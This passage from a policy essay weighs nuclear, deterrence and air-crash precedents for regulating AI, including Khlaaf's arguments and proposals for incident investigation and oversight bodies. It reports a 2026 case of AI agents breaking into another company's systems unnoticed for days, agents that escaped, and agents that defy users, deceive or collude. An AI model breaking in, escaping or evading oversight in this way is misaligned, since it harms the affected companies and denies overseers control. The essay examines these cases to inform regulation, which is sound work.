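| Terrorists misuse an AI model | Very little, because they have no large project to lose |

The second row matters most for accidents. A government may fear a rival's misaligned AI as much as the rival's ambitions, and it doesn't have to share the rival's confidence that the system is safe. If states drew the line at something visible, such as handing most AI research over to AI, a threat could stop a developer even if it believed its system was aligned. Like ending the bomber flights, this would reduce the number of chances for an accident, but it wouldn't make the systems below the line any safer.

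Deterrence could also make AI projects more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* lists a higher risk of misalignment as a possible side effect of deterrence. For example, a government that feared sabotage might hide its projects, and outside safety reviewers could not examine a project they did not know about. Cold War deterrence also increased the risk of accidents, because the need to be ready to retaliate put armed bombers in the air.

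### Khlaaf's case for regulating today's systems

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf arrives at similar rules from almost the opposite starting point. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she argues that AI companies invoke nuclear risks without accepting nuclear rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licences for very capable future models but complained that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones.

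Khlaaf explains that nuclear engineers assume small failures can combine into large ones, so regulators check every part of a plant, down to the concrete. A small software bug contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. If companies cannot stop today's AI from discriminating or making cyberattacks cheaper, they are unlikely to be able to control something more powerful. Khlaaf therefore wants companies to apply now existing nuclear-level methods to the hardware, software and data in high-risk uses of AI.

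Khlaaf doubts the argument about extinction because nobody had a scientific basis for saying how or when AI would match human intelligence, if it ever did, whereas physicists could study a nuclear catastrophe using known science. Khlaaf also opposes a general licence for AI. AI runs on ordinary hardware and software, so a broad licensing rule could cover much of computing and restrict its basic tools to a privileged few.

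In 2026, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems, and their developer did not notice for days. This supports the first half of the case, Khlaaf's argument about uncontrolled small failures. It weakens the second half by making loss of control much less hypothetical than it was in 2023, though it does not show that extinction is likely. Licensing could be limited to the most capable models, if regulators could define them well, much as the select-agent programme covers a short list of hazards without licensing all of microbiology.

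Khlaaf has since warned that AI is weakening nuclear rules. AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028, according to a paper by Guerra and Khlaaf. Both support nuclear power but worry that regulators will rush licences to meet this demand. In AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is "safe because we make it safe", through long licensing reviews and learning from failures. AI regulators who copy the NRC should therefore look at which of its reviews found faults, and not assume that its newest and fastest procedures are worth copying.

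### Which proposals the precedents support

Investigating incidents has the best support, because investigators don't need to know in advance how AI will fail. METR proposed in July 2026 that developers keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their users, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, what in their training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. They would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

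Someone must also be able to compel the developer to cooperate. OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation into the July attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports Wildeford's point that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did this after a crash. Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (reported in Common Dreams). The board investigates American air crashes and can demand documents and testimony. It does not fine airlines or decide who is liable, so people have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

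Incident reports should cover events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes. Besides preventing repeats, the reports would help to reveal new dangers, test safeguards and set insurance premiums. Ortega, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, wants developers to decide beforehand which events they must report. This would make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient event afterwards, as the NRC's inspectors dismissed the rust at Davis-Besse.

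The next measure, limiting what AI systems can reach, is the closest thing developers have to passive safety, but the July attack shows that they should not rely on it alone. Stix and colleagues also want emergency plans that officials can carry out quickly. Such plans are most useful against a system that spreads, because it can make more copies of itself with each day of delay.

Several researchers in Hatz's review want a single outside body, with enough expertise to understand what it finds, to oversee AI from development to use. Stein and colleagues suggest that private auditors could check a company's management and security while the public body carried out the tests most critical to safety. This would combine expertise like METR's with the legal powers of the NRC.

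None of these proposals binds developers in other countries. The findings of an investigation may be the easiest part to share with them, as American officials found with the idea of a coded lock for nuclear weapons. A foreign company can read why another developer's agents escaped and check its own systems for the same fault without giving a rival access to them.
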